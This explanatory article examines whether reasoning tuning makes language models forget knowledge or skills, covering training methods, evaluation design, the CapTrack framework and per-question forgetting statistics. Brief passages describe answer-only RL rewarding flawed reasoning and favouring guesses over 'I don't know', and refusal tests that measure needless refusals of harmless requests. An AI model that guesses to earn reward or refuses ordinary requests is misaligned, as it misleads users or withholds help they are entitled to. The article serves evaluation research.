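# Does Tuning a Language Model to Reason Better Cost It Other Abilities or Knowledge?

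## How models are tuned to reason better, and what the tuning could damage

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Reasoning tuning is extra training that gets the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This step-by-step text is called a reasoning trace or, in many papers, a chain of thought. Reasoning tuning has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming. But it also changes the stored numbers that hold everything else the model learned, so it may worsen abilities it wasn't meant to affect, such as recalling a date, keeping to a word limit or admitting ignorance. The amount of damage varies widely. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) describes training runs that improved similarly on the new task, though some caused little forgetting and others caused catastrophic forgetting.

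### How a model stores what it learns

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, training it to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each error leads to a slight adjustment of the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn input into output. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Further training on requests paired with good replies turns it into an instruct model. Reasoning tuning can start from either kind, and the exact version it starts from is called the starting checkpoint. Any damage from the tuning is judged by comparing the tuned model with that checkpoint.

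No table of facts exists inside the model, but researchers have a fair idea of where facts end up. Nearly all language models are transformers, which stack two sorts of layer: attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position by itself. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the feed-forward layer as a lookup:

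FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The vector x represents the text so far, each row of K is a key, each row of V is a value, and f is a simple non-linear function. When x resembles a key, that key scores highly and the layer adds more of the matching value to its output. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises how a model answers a question about a person. Early attention layers combine the pieces of the name, feed-forward layers retrieve information associated with it, and late attention layers select the attribute asked for, such as the birthplace. Researchers know less about which parts of a model produce its skills. They look for circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a skill together, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures how much later training degrades them.

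Facts in a language model share weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that adjusting the weights for one new fact therefore also changes the model's internal state for every input that resembles it. This does limited harm during pretraining, because old and new material are mixed together and training on the old material keeps correcting the drift. When a model trains only on a narrow set of new texts, the old material is missing and the drift isn't corrected.

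Training a neural network on new material can erase what it learned earlier. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by round 15. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss "catastrophic interference", now more commonly known as "catastrophic forgetting".

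### One problem, tuned for in three ways

Suppose a model is asked what 18 pens cost if they come in packs of three at 4 dollars a pack. A good reasoning trace would be "18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs, and 6 × 4 = 24", but a bad one could reach the same number by chance, as in "18 ÷ 3 = 6, and 18 + 6 = 24".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model the good trace and trains it to reproduce the text. A person can write the trace, but developers of reasoning models often take it from a stronger model that has already had reasoning training, a practice Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes under the name distillation. The quantity that training pushes down is

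loss = −Σ log p(next token | question, earlier tokens of the trace)

and every token in the trace counts towards it. The word "packs" matters as much as the 24. A model that would have begun "each pen costs 4/3 of a dollar", which also works, gets pushed off its own correct method and onto someone else's. So SFT rewards resemblance to the examples, and that includes their length, layout and tone. It leaves the model's behaviour on everything else unconstrained, because nothing in the loss refers to, for instance, the capital of Australia.

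Ranking or scoring works on whole responses. Suppose the model has written both of the traces above. A judge, human or machine, prefers the one that counts packs, and training makes traces like it more likely and traces like the other less likely. Developers can first fit a reward model, a separate network that learns from many such judgements to score new text, and then tune the language model to earn higher scores. They can also train directly on the preferred and rejected pairs, or have a judge score each step. This approach seems to help most when responses are graded more finely than pass or fail. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports that models trained to rank responses beat models trained to imitate good ones when quality varied by degree, and did about equally well when responses were labelled only right or wrong.

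A judge can mark down "18 + 6" even though the answer is correct. But this kind of tuning rewards whatever the judge rates highly, which is only a stand-in for good reasoning, and it doesn't constrain anything the judge overlooks. Lambert notes that early systems trained on human preferences drifted towards longer answers for marginal gains in the rankings.

Reinforcement learning (RL), in the form most used for reasoning, drops the judge and checks the final answer. The model attempts the pens problem, say, eight times. Five attempts end in 24 and earn a reward of 1; the other three earn 0. An update makes the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. Lambert puts the number of passes over the same few problems at hundreds or thousands, against one or two for ordinary instruction tuning. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison,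 so many developers keep only problems that the starting checkpoint solves 20 to 80% of the time. (Repeated attempts also give a common measure of ability, pass@k: the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The pens problem counts as solved at pass@8.)

The reward depends only on the final answer, 24, and not on the steps before it, so "18 + 6 = 24" gets full marks. "I don't know" gets zero, the same as a wrong number, so under this simple scheme a guess with any chance of being right always has a higher expected reward than declining to answer.

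RL does have one feature that might protect old abilities. The model practises on text it has just written itself, known as on-policy data, whereas SFT on borrowed traces pulls it towards text it might never have produced. Developers can add an explicit brake as well, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / q(y)]

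The sum runs over the possible outputs y, with p for the tuned model and q for the starting checkpoint. If the checkpoint gave "24" a probability of 0.5, the tuned model gives it 0.9, and one other answer has the remaining probability in each case, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The divergence between identical models is zero. Subtracting a multiple of it from the reward discourages the model from moving far from the checkpoint, but Lambert reports that many reasoning runs removed this penalty to allow more exploration. Developers who keep it normally compute it on answers to the training problems, so it protects unrelated knowledge, such as the capital of Australia, indirectly at best.

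In practice, developers combine these methods. A developer may start with SFT on another model's reasoning traces, continue with RL on answers, and finish with preference tuning for style. An observed loss of ability or knowledge could then come from any of these stages.

### Four kinds of damage

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a question the model answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly afterward. For example, the starting checkpoint might name Canberra as the capital of Australia and the tuned model might not. The reverse, a wrong answer that becomes right, is called backward transfer. For a whole test, the gain is the rise in score on the task the developers trained for, and the loss is the fall in score on tasks they did not train for. Neither forgetting nor loss implies that the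 knowledge is gone. The paper notes that its forgetting measure may pick up a failure to draw out knowledge the model still holds.

In the worst case, tuning erases the fact. The weights no longer connect Australia with Canberra, and reteaching the link takes about as long as teaching the model something new. Early researchers used relearning time as a test. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but then relearned it very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting is more complete.

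A fact can also survive without appearing in the answer. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it knows, through the prompt, the answer format or a little training, and in this case it would bring Canberra back. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on one task and then on another, and its performance on the first task fell. They recovered nearly 100% of that performance from checkpoints in the first 150 steps of the new training, and 96% from the end of it. Erasure and failed access can also occur in the same run. When Palit and colleagues trained a model only on certain new facts, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned although the old facts never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly and permanently declined.

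Tuning could also damage skills, which are procedures more than items of knowledge. A tuned model may still hold the fact about Canberra but misread a passage, translate clumsily or write three paragraphs when the user asked for one word. Harmon and colleagues list an earlier study in which performance declined after fine-tuning mainly because the model became worse at following instructions. That would have lowered its score on a knowledge test even where it still had the knowledge.

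Finally, tuning may change a model's defaults, meaning what it does when the prompt leaves the matter open. Lambert gives a harmless example in which two models were asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush and then rambled on into scraps of web text, while Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave the same name and the dates in two sentences. Harmon and colleagues found an unhelpful change in models specialised for programming, which could answer a similar question and then append code, sometimes containing further answers, making it hard to tell which answer to grade. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

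Refusing and guessing are defaults too. The hallucination rate measures guessing. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%. Definitions differ between studies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same phrase for how often a model adds information missing from the text it was given, so its figures of 21% for a tuned model and 41% for its predecessor GPT-3 can't be compared with the rate defined here.

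Distinguishing these cases matters because some take much more work to repair than others. An erased fact has to be taught again. A fact the model holds but does not produce may need only light training or a better prompt, and if only the format has changed, a more careful grader may be enough.

### The alignment tax

The idea that useful training might reduce a model's abilities had a name, *alignment tax*, before reasoning models existed. Wiktionary's entry dates the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it to mean what people give up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what its users want, when a more competent one is available without that guarantee. The tax can also be added development time, the subject of a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky listed as further reading in the EA Forum's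 *alignment tax* entry.

Researchers began measuring the "alignment tax" when they started training models on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and then on rankings by paid labellers. The labellers much preferred the tuned model's answers, but its scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings (HellaSwag) and on translation from French to English. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) uses what is now the usual procedure. It takes an instruction-tuned model, trains it on human feedback, and compares the two versions on question answering, reading and translation. The same comparison works for reasoning tuning, although the word "alignment" fits poorly because the goal is different.

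The tax can also be negative, meaning that tuning improves other abilities. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave models of several sizes a long prompt full of helpful, honest conversations. The prompt made small models write worse code, but models with 13 and 52 billion weights wrote better code. It also slightly lowered scores at every size on a word-prediction test called Lambada, though formatting details changed the scores far more. When a tuned model drops a point or two on a test, formatting may therefore be the reason.

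### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers expect reasoning tuning to overwrite what a model learned earlier, because it changes the same weights and uses a narrow range of texts. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. When they then trained it on new people, its memory of the old ones deteriorated quickly. Longer pretraining may not prevent such losses. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that prolonged pretraining makes a model forget more when developers fine-tune it. However, the biography experiment taught new facts that compete directly with old ones, while reasoning traces consist largely of calculation and argument. It is much less clear how much training on those traces alters the weights that store facts such as birthplaces.

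The other camp expects better reasoning to help with nearly every task, including recall. It thinks pretraining supplies most of the ability and later tuning mainly brings it out, so little should be lost. Lambert defends a version of this view but expects it to hold only for lighter tuning, and tuning is getting heavier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on RL for its reasoning model R1, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining its base model, and developers have since moved to much larger RL runs.

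The best evidence that reasoning can aid recall comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. It counted as known if the model could usually answer all four of its differently worded questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% without a reasoning trace. When allowed to think first, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know when answering directly. A model that has learned to write good traces might therefore recall more facts, even with no new ones in its weights.

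That effect is real, but the experiment switches thinking on and off in a finished model. It does not compare a model before and after it was trained to think, so it would not reveal any facts lost in that training. With GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, the researchers obtained the traces by prompting alone, so part of the benefit may be available without tuning.

Both camps could be right about the same model. If tuning erased 50 facts but helped the model recall 80 others that it used to get wrong, its average score on a test of factual knowledge would go up.

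## Choosing what to compare and which abilities to test

To find those 50 lost facts, a tester would have to compare the tuned model with the right predecessor, question both fairly, and ask about those facts.

### The starting checkpoint

A tuned model's score shows the effect of tuning only when compared with the untuned model's score. A reasoning model that answers 70% of history questions correctly might have answered 78% correctly before tuning, or 65%. One 2023 study reported its tuned model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but not the untuned model's, so readers can't tell whether the tuning helped or hurt.

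Another company's model is a poor substitute for the starting checkpoint, since the two differ in size, pretraining data and much else. Even a model trained from the same checkpoint can be the wrong choice. The reasoning model QwQ-32B and the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B both started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Comparing them is a sensible way to choose which one to use, but it doesn't reveal what QwQ lost, because the chat model may have lost the same things during its own training.

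When the starting point is a base model, the comparison can confuse better reasoning with better instruction following. Base models tend to ramble, so they often fail questions they could answer. Tuning on reasoning traces teaches such a model to reason, but also to respond to a request and then stop. Harmon and colleagues saw large gains in mathematics and logic when developers tuned base models for reasoning, and concluded that much of the improvement came from better instruction following. The comparison also can't detect damage to instruction following or refusal, because a base model has little of either to lose.

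The cleanest remedy is to start from an instruct model. If the developer has already started from a base model, the chat model built from the same base can serve as a control. The tester compares the change from base model to chat model with the change from base model to reasoning model. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting in the chat and reasoning models, and larger gains from reasoning training. This hints that training on reasoning traces causes little forgetting beyond what ordinary instruction tuning would, although the training recipes differed in many other ways.

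### Test conditions

Both models should normally get the same prompt, decoding settings and token limit, but identical conditions aren't always fair. For example, the programming models that appended code to their answers seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given bare chat-style questions, but much of this "specious" forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples (a few-shot prompt). Harmon and colleagues therefore gave worked examples to all base models, and gave instruct models a plain question with an instruction to think step by step.

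Few-shot prompts help a base model show what it knows. When the base model is the starting checkpoint, they make measured losses larger and gains smaller than they would be if the prompt contained only the question. Few-shot prompts don't suit safety tests, because an example of a refusal would nudge the model towards refusing. Harmon and colleagues therefore ran safety tests only when both models in a pair were instruct models.

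Decoding settings control how a model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures allow less likely ones. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) used temperature 0 throughout so that differences in score would come from the weights rather than from chance in sampling. Harmon and colleagues used 0.6 and repeated every test at least three times. Temperature 0 takes less compute and is easier to reproduce, but it produces only one line of reasoning per problem. It also doesn't match how people will use the tuned model if they run it at a higher temperature. For reasoning models, repeated sampling seems the better default.

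A tight token limit mostly hurts the tuned model. Its reasoning traces are long, and if it hits the limit before reaching an answer, it scores zero on that question, which looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens and never needed more. A generous limit favors the tuned model, because it may write many times as much on each question as the checkpoint it started from. Reporting average answer length beside each score lets readers see that difference.

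Whether the models reason before answering can affect the results more than any of these settings. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning first let models recall many facts they couldn't recall when answering directly. Suppose the starting checkpoint gets 60% of factual questions right when answering directly and 66% when told to reason, and the tuned model gets 56% and 70%. A tester who compares the checkpoint's direct answers with the tuned model's reasoned ones sees a gain of ten points. Testing both models the same way shows a loss of four points without reasoning and a gain of four with it. Both figures are useful because some users will turn reasoning off to save time or money. If the tuned model's reasoning can't be turned off, the tester can at least prompt the checkpoint to reason step by step.

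The grader also needs checking. Some programming models stored the correct letter in a variable and printed it, and others gave a number where the question asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues compared simple pattern matching with a language model that extracted the answers. The overall trends were the same, but Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, which appeared unusually damaged under pattern matching, appeared less so when the language model extracted its answers.

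### The CapTrack framework

Most research on forgetting has focused on factual knowledge. Thede and colleagues listed what 13 earlier studies had tested and found that none had covered tool use, multi-turn conversation or citation. Their framework, CapTrack, divides a model's abilities into three groups called CAN, WILL and HOW.

CAN is what the model can do when prompted ideally. It includes knowledge and skills, reasoning, understanding a supplied text, and sticking to the evidence. It also includes robustness, meaning whether these abilities hold when the question's wording, subject or language changes.

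WILL covers what the model does by default, including whether it attempts or refuses a task, how much information it offers, how long its answers are, and how many hedges and bullet points it uses. For example, a model might still know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but now reply with one word where it used to add a useful sentence. CapTrack would record that change under WILL.

The HOW group tests how reliably the model carries out instructions. It covers explicit constraints, strict output formats, calls to software tools, commitments from earlier in a conversation, very long inputs and correct citation. A model that knows about Canberra but doesn't use the data format the user asked for fails in this group.

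Thede and colleagues assembled the suite from 28 existing benchmarks, because new ones take great effort to build and soon become too easy. They adapted several. For example, they reworded questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also asked for answers to both in a rigid data format. To see how models handle an incomplete request, they cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question. The paper reports a total of about 19,300 items, but its counts for the individual benchmarks add up to 14,541, perhaps because they include a question only once even if it appears in several forms.

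The suite produces 52 measures, 14 of which use another language model as a judge. The judge checks one narrow point at a time, such as whether a passage supports a single claim, and isn't told which model wrote the text. Using other judges changed the results little, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

CapTrack reports each result as a relative deviation from the starting model:

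deviation = 100% × (tuned score − starting score) / starting score

Measured as relative change, a fall from 80 to 72 and a fall from 10 to 9 are both −10%. CapTrack uses this measure and divides it into severity bands. Relative change puts accuracy, refusal rates and answer lengths on one scale, but it magnifies changes in low scores. Gemma 3 4B improved by almost 350% on one medical test after instruction tuning, which was possible only because it started below 23%. Relative changes should therefore appear next to the raw scores.

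### Seven models tuned on law and medicine

Thede and colleagues took seven instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights each, and tuned them on legal or medical data. For instruction tuning, a form of SFT, they used 60,000 requests with good replies, half of them from the chosen domain. For preference tuning, they used 126,000 pairs of better and worse replies, 40% of them from the domain. They did the preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on such pairs and measures changes against a frozen copy of the starting model, discouraging the tuned model from diverging far from that copy.

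After legal tuning, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A tester who used only the first two benchmarks would have missed this loss.

Among the CAN abilities, working in other languages was generally the most vulnerable. Instruction tuning on legal data cut Llama's multilingual score by 29.4%, while understanding of supplied texts hardly changed in any model family. Llama's ability to keep to earlier commitments in a conversation fell by 16.6% and Gemma's by 10.2%. Larger models didn't consistently lose less ability than smaller ones.

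CapTrack's category names can be misleading. Its category for "parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in the weights, includes mathematics and programming tests as well as tests of facts. After instruction tuning, the category's score fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because of lower scores on the mathematics and programming tests.

Instruction tuning did much more damage than DPO, but in the main runs it also used different data and a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) five times as high. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a matched comparison, giving both methods the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average deviation was −12.66% for instruction tuning and −2.71% for DPO, close to DPO's −2.43% in the main runs. This is fairly strong evidence that the training method itself matters, although the data can't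 be matched exactly because instruction tuning uses single good replies and DPO uses pairs of ranked replies.

Running DPO after instruction tuning also reversed some of the damage. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the starting model's after instruction tuning, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. Testing only the final model would have shown almost no change in this ability, so it helps to save and test the model after each stage of a pipeline.

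Some of the largest changes may not be harmful. Instruction tuning reduced verbosity by 39.3% in Gemma and 35.8% in Llama, and plenty of lawyers would welcome shorter answers. Thede and colleagues distinguish such drift from a loss of ability. Gemma's score on the test with the missing question fell by 54.9% because the model refused more often instead of attempting the task. That result is harder to interpret, because declining may well be right when there is no question to answer, and someone worried about guessing could see the drop as an improvement.

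### What carries over to reasoning tuning

These experiments tuned models on legal and medical material, not on reasoning, so they give no reason to expect a reasoning model to lose 16.4% of its multilingual score. But they do show that steady results on a knowledge test and an instruction test don't rule out large losses elsewhere.

That lesson probably applies beyond law and medicine. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with general-purpose training data, some abilities suffered less and others more. They also tried GRPO, an RL algorithm often used for reasoning, on three medium-sized models. The average deviation was about −4%, and Llama lost more than that in following instructions and keeping to formats. This trial is the closest to reasoning tuning, but it used a learned reward model to score the legal answers, whereas reasoning RL usually checks the final answer.

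The ranking of methods is less certain to carry over. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained by SFT and those trained by RL. Their comparison does concern reasoning, but it can't settle the matter because it used finished models with different data and starting points.

CapTrack's convention of treating a fall in verbosity as forgetting could also mislead. Reasoning tuning often makes models write more, so a model that had become long-winded would appear to have improved.

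### A suite for a reasoning-tuned model

A full CapTrack run isn't always practical. The smaller suite below keeps the abilities most likely to matter and adds a few things CapTrack lacks. The tester should run it alongside tests of the mathematics or programming that the tuning was meant to improve, to compare any loss with the gain.

| Ability | Tests | What a worse result can reveal | What the tests miss |
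|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | MMLU-Pro, with a score for each subject | Broad losses and the subjects they affect | Facts the model recognises in a list but can't produce; lucky guesses |
| Open-answer recall | PopQA, plus fresh questions on obscure facts, with "I don't know" allowed | Facts the model no longer produces; more guessing | Whether a missing fact is gone or just hard to reach |
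| Instruction following | IFEval, FollowBench | Broken word limits, formats and other constraints | Whether the content is correct or useful |
| Other languages | MLQA reading questions, MGSM mathematics problems | Weaker understanding or reasoning outside English | Fluency, local knowledge and untested languages |
| Multi-turn dialogue | Second turn of MT-Bench, StructFlowBench | Neglect of earlier instructions | Long conversations; small changes |
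| Refusals | HarmBench, plus harmless requests that sound dangerous | Help with harmful requests; needless refusals | Determined attempts to get round a refusal |

A comparison should include both multiple-choice and open-answer tests because reasoning helps with them in different ways. A model that reasons well can eliminate wrong options, so its multiple-choice score might rise even as it recalls fewer facts. Scores by subject are also useful because an overall average could hide losses in some subjects behind gains in mathematics. In reasoning models trained from base models, Harmon and colleagues found more forgetting in culture and general knowledge than in other areas.

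MGSM can mislead in a similar way. It consists of school mathematics problems in ten languages besides English, so a model tuned on mathematics may score higher while its command of Swahili or Thai gets worse. Reading-comprehension questions, such as those in MLQA, are a useful additional check.

Instruction-following tests should grade only the final answer. A user who asks for 50 words doesn't expect the reasoning trace to obey the limit. In multi-turn tests, the tester should either keep earlier traces in the conversation or remove them, and do so consistently for every model that writes them. The dialogue tests are small, with 80 conversations in MT-Bench and 155 in StructFlowBench, so a drop of a few points on either is weak evidence that a model got worse.

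CapTrack tests for needless refusals by checking whether models decline ordinary mathematics problems. Only a very badly damaged model would decline these, so harmless questions about poisons or computer viruses are a better test, provided both models being compared are instruct models.

### Which tests are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and differences between them are no longer reliable. They measure this with an index:

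S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the gap is half its standard error, the saturation index S is about 0.78, which counts as high. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Keeping the questions secret or asking for open-ended answers didn't seem to reduce saturation, but benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

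MMLU is the clearest case of a test that no longer separates frontier models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts that limit at the point where many of them exceed 90%, which MMLU passed some time ago. The published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave it out, though *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers may omit a test for other reasons. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also lists GSM8K and SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, as tests where models are close to the maximum score. MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems, so its scores in widely spoken languages are probably close to the maximum too. MMLU-Pro, IFEval, MT-Bench and HarmBench date from 2023 and 2024 and may no longer separate the best models either.

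Saturation is less of a problem when testing for losses than when ranking models, because a checkpoint that scores 95% still has plenty of room to fall. Many of the models that people tune are also well below the frontier. But easy tests cover well-known facts, which tuning would probably disturb last, so a model could keep all of those and still lose thousands of obscure ones.

The suite therefore includes fresh questions on obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes a way to produce them, originally developed to estimate how many weights a model has. The method draws facts from Wikidata, a public database, and sorts them into tiers by rarity. Generating a new set takes a few hours of computing, so a tester can replace questions that may have leaked into training data.

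When models score near the top of a test, the text of their answers can still help to compare them. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions to easy problems, then used the comparisons to predict how well the models that wrote the solutions would do on harder problems. Their predictions had less than a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But when they calibrated the method on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Models before and after reasoning tuning differ in style much as those two groups do, so the method can suggest which abilities to examine but can't replace harder questions.

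## Counting what was lost, question by question

Most reports compare the average scores of the original and tuned models on the same questions. This can miss a great deal of forgetting, because each answer gained cancels one lost. Harmon and colleagues object that knowledge doesn't cancel this way, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

The losses that averages hide are large enough to matter in practice. Harmon and colleagues found substantially more forgetting in a family of programming models when they counted question by question than when they compared averages. Some results moved from what they call low forgetting (under 10%) to moderate (10 to 20%).

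### Four outcomes for each question

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The starting checkpoint gets 800 right and the tuned model gets 700 right. Matching up their answers gives four groups:

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before tuning | 660 | 140 | 800 |
| Wrong before tuning | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

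Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, here 14%. Backward transfer (BT) is the share that went from wrong to right, here 4%. F minus BT always equals the fall in average score, here 10 points.

The averages show only that difference. Scores of 80% and 70% would also result if the model lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or lost 300 and gained 200. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to save both models' answers to every question. The tester can then also read the 140 lost answers to see whether they concern one subject or share a formatting fault.

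### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of the checkpoint's 800 right answers were lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either has learned the answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, three in four guesses are wrong, so 200 wrong answers imply about 267 guesses, about 67 of them right. The checkpoint had therefore learned about 733 of the answers. If one of the 67 lucky answers comes out wrong after tuning, F goes up even though the model had never learned that fact.

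The method estimates the number of these flips by multiplying the share of lucky answers before tuning by the share of wrong answers after it:

chance flips = (1 − pre)(1 − post) / (k − 1)

Here pre and post are the accuracies before and after tuning, so the result is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02, or 20 questions. Subtracting this from F gives a corrected F of 12%.

BT also needs a correction, because the model can guess wrong before tuning and right afterward. Swapping pre and post doesn't change the formula, so this correction is also 2%. It lowers BT from 4% to 2% and leaves the net loss at 10 points. The two corrected figures always differ by the net loss unless a negative result is set to zero. If BT had been 1%, for example, its corrected value would be 0% instead of −1%.

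The paper's illustration gives the wrong corrected figure, which could mislead anyone checking their own code against it. For the same accuracies, 80% and 70% on four-option questions, and a raw F of 10%, the paper reports "about 6%", but the formula gives 8%.

A model can't forget what it never knew, so Harmon and colleagues also report a ceiling on F:

ceiling = (k × pre − 1) / (k − 1)

In the example, this is 2.2 / 3 = 73.3%, the same 733 answers as before. Dividing a loss by the ceiling gives the share of knowledge lost. A corrected F of 12% means this model lost about 16% of its knowledge. A checkpoint that scored only 40% would have a ceiling of 20%, so the same 12% would be more than half of its knowledge.

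The ceiling formula implies that the tuned model, which scored 70%, can answer about 60% of the questions without guessing. That share has fallen by 13.3 points, but the score fell by only 10 because the model still guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions whose answers it has lost. Correct guesses would keep even a model that had lost all its knowledge below the ceiling, with a corrected F of 55%.

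### When the guessing assumptions fail

The correction probably counts too few chance flips. It applies the tuned model's error rate on all 1,000 questions, 30%, to the 67 lucky answers. But those came from questions the checkpoint could answer only by guessing, and tuning on mathematics problems probably didn't teach it many of the answers. If the tuned model guesses afresh on these questions, it will get three-quarters of them wrong. That would make 50 chance flips, or 5% of all questions instead of 2%, which would lower the corrected F to 9% and move the model from moderate forgetting to low.

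Partial knowledge makes chance flips more common. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses between the other two, so if it gets 200 questions wrong, it should get about 200 right by luck. If it guessed again, about 100 of those lucky answers would become wrong. A habit of always picking B when unsure makes chance flips rarer, because the model repeats its lucky answers, and there may be almost no flips to subtract.

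If a model keeps guessing at the same questions, luck should turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. Only 40 answers in the example went from wrong to right for any reason, so luck probably explains no more than about 40 of the losses, leaving between 100 and 140 that it doesn't explain. The formula's estimate of 120 is in the middle of this range, partly by coincidence.

Harmon and colleagues tested their correction against a stricter count, which used pairs of repeated runs of each test. A question counted as forgotten only if the model got it right in both runs before tuning and wrong in both runs after it. They left out questions on which a model's two runs disagreed. This removes most lucky guesses, since a random guess among four options has one chance in 16 of being right twice. The two measures were highly correlated and showed the same overall trends. This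 is good evidence for using the corrected figure to rank models, but weaker evidence that the figure itself is right, because two measures can rise and fall together even if one is always too high.

On open-answer questions, a random guess at a name or a date is almost never right, so F needs no correction for guessing.

### The margin of error on the net loss

The 1,000 questions are only a sample of those the tester could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different loss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference between the two models on each question. Each question counts as −1 if the model lost the answer, +1 if it gained it and 0 if nothing changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary from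 sample to sample, then depends only on F, BT and the number of questions N:

standard error = √[(F + BT − (F − BT)²) / N]

This calculation uses the raw values of F and BT. In the example it gives √[(0.14 + 0.04 − 0.01) / 1,000], or 1.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, so the net loss is 10 points plus or minus 2.6. Ignoring the pairing and treating the scores as coming from two separate exams would give a margin of 3.8 points. Pairing narrows the margin because both models tend to get the same questions right.

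Published results often give only average scores, which aren't enough to calculate the paired standard error exactly. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of a single model's score, √[p(1 − p) / N], where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. For the checkpoint in the example, this formula gives 1.26 points, very close to the exact figure.

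Many individual answers can change even when the average loss is too small to detect. If the model had lost 95 answers and gained 85, the net loss would be 1 point plus or minus 2.6, which is consistent with no loss. With that many changed answers, Miller's sample-size formula implies that a tester needs about 1,560 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points, and about 14,000 for a loss of 1 point. Many popular tests are far smaller. The programming test HumanEval has 164 questions, and Wang puts the smallest difference it can reliably detect between two typical models at about 8 points, even with pairing, if each model answers each question once.

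All these figures hold only if the questions are independent. In MGSM they aren't, because its 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in German probably can't solve it in French. When Miller took such groups into account, the standard error of real models' scores was 1.9 times the naive figure on MGSM and three times on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so asking 500 questions four times gives 500 independent questions, not 2,000.

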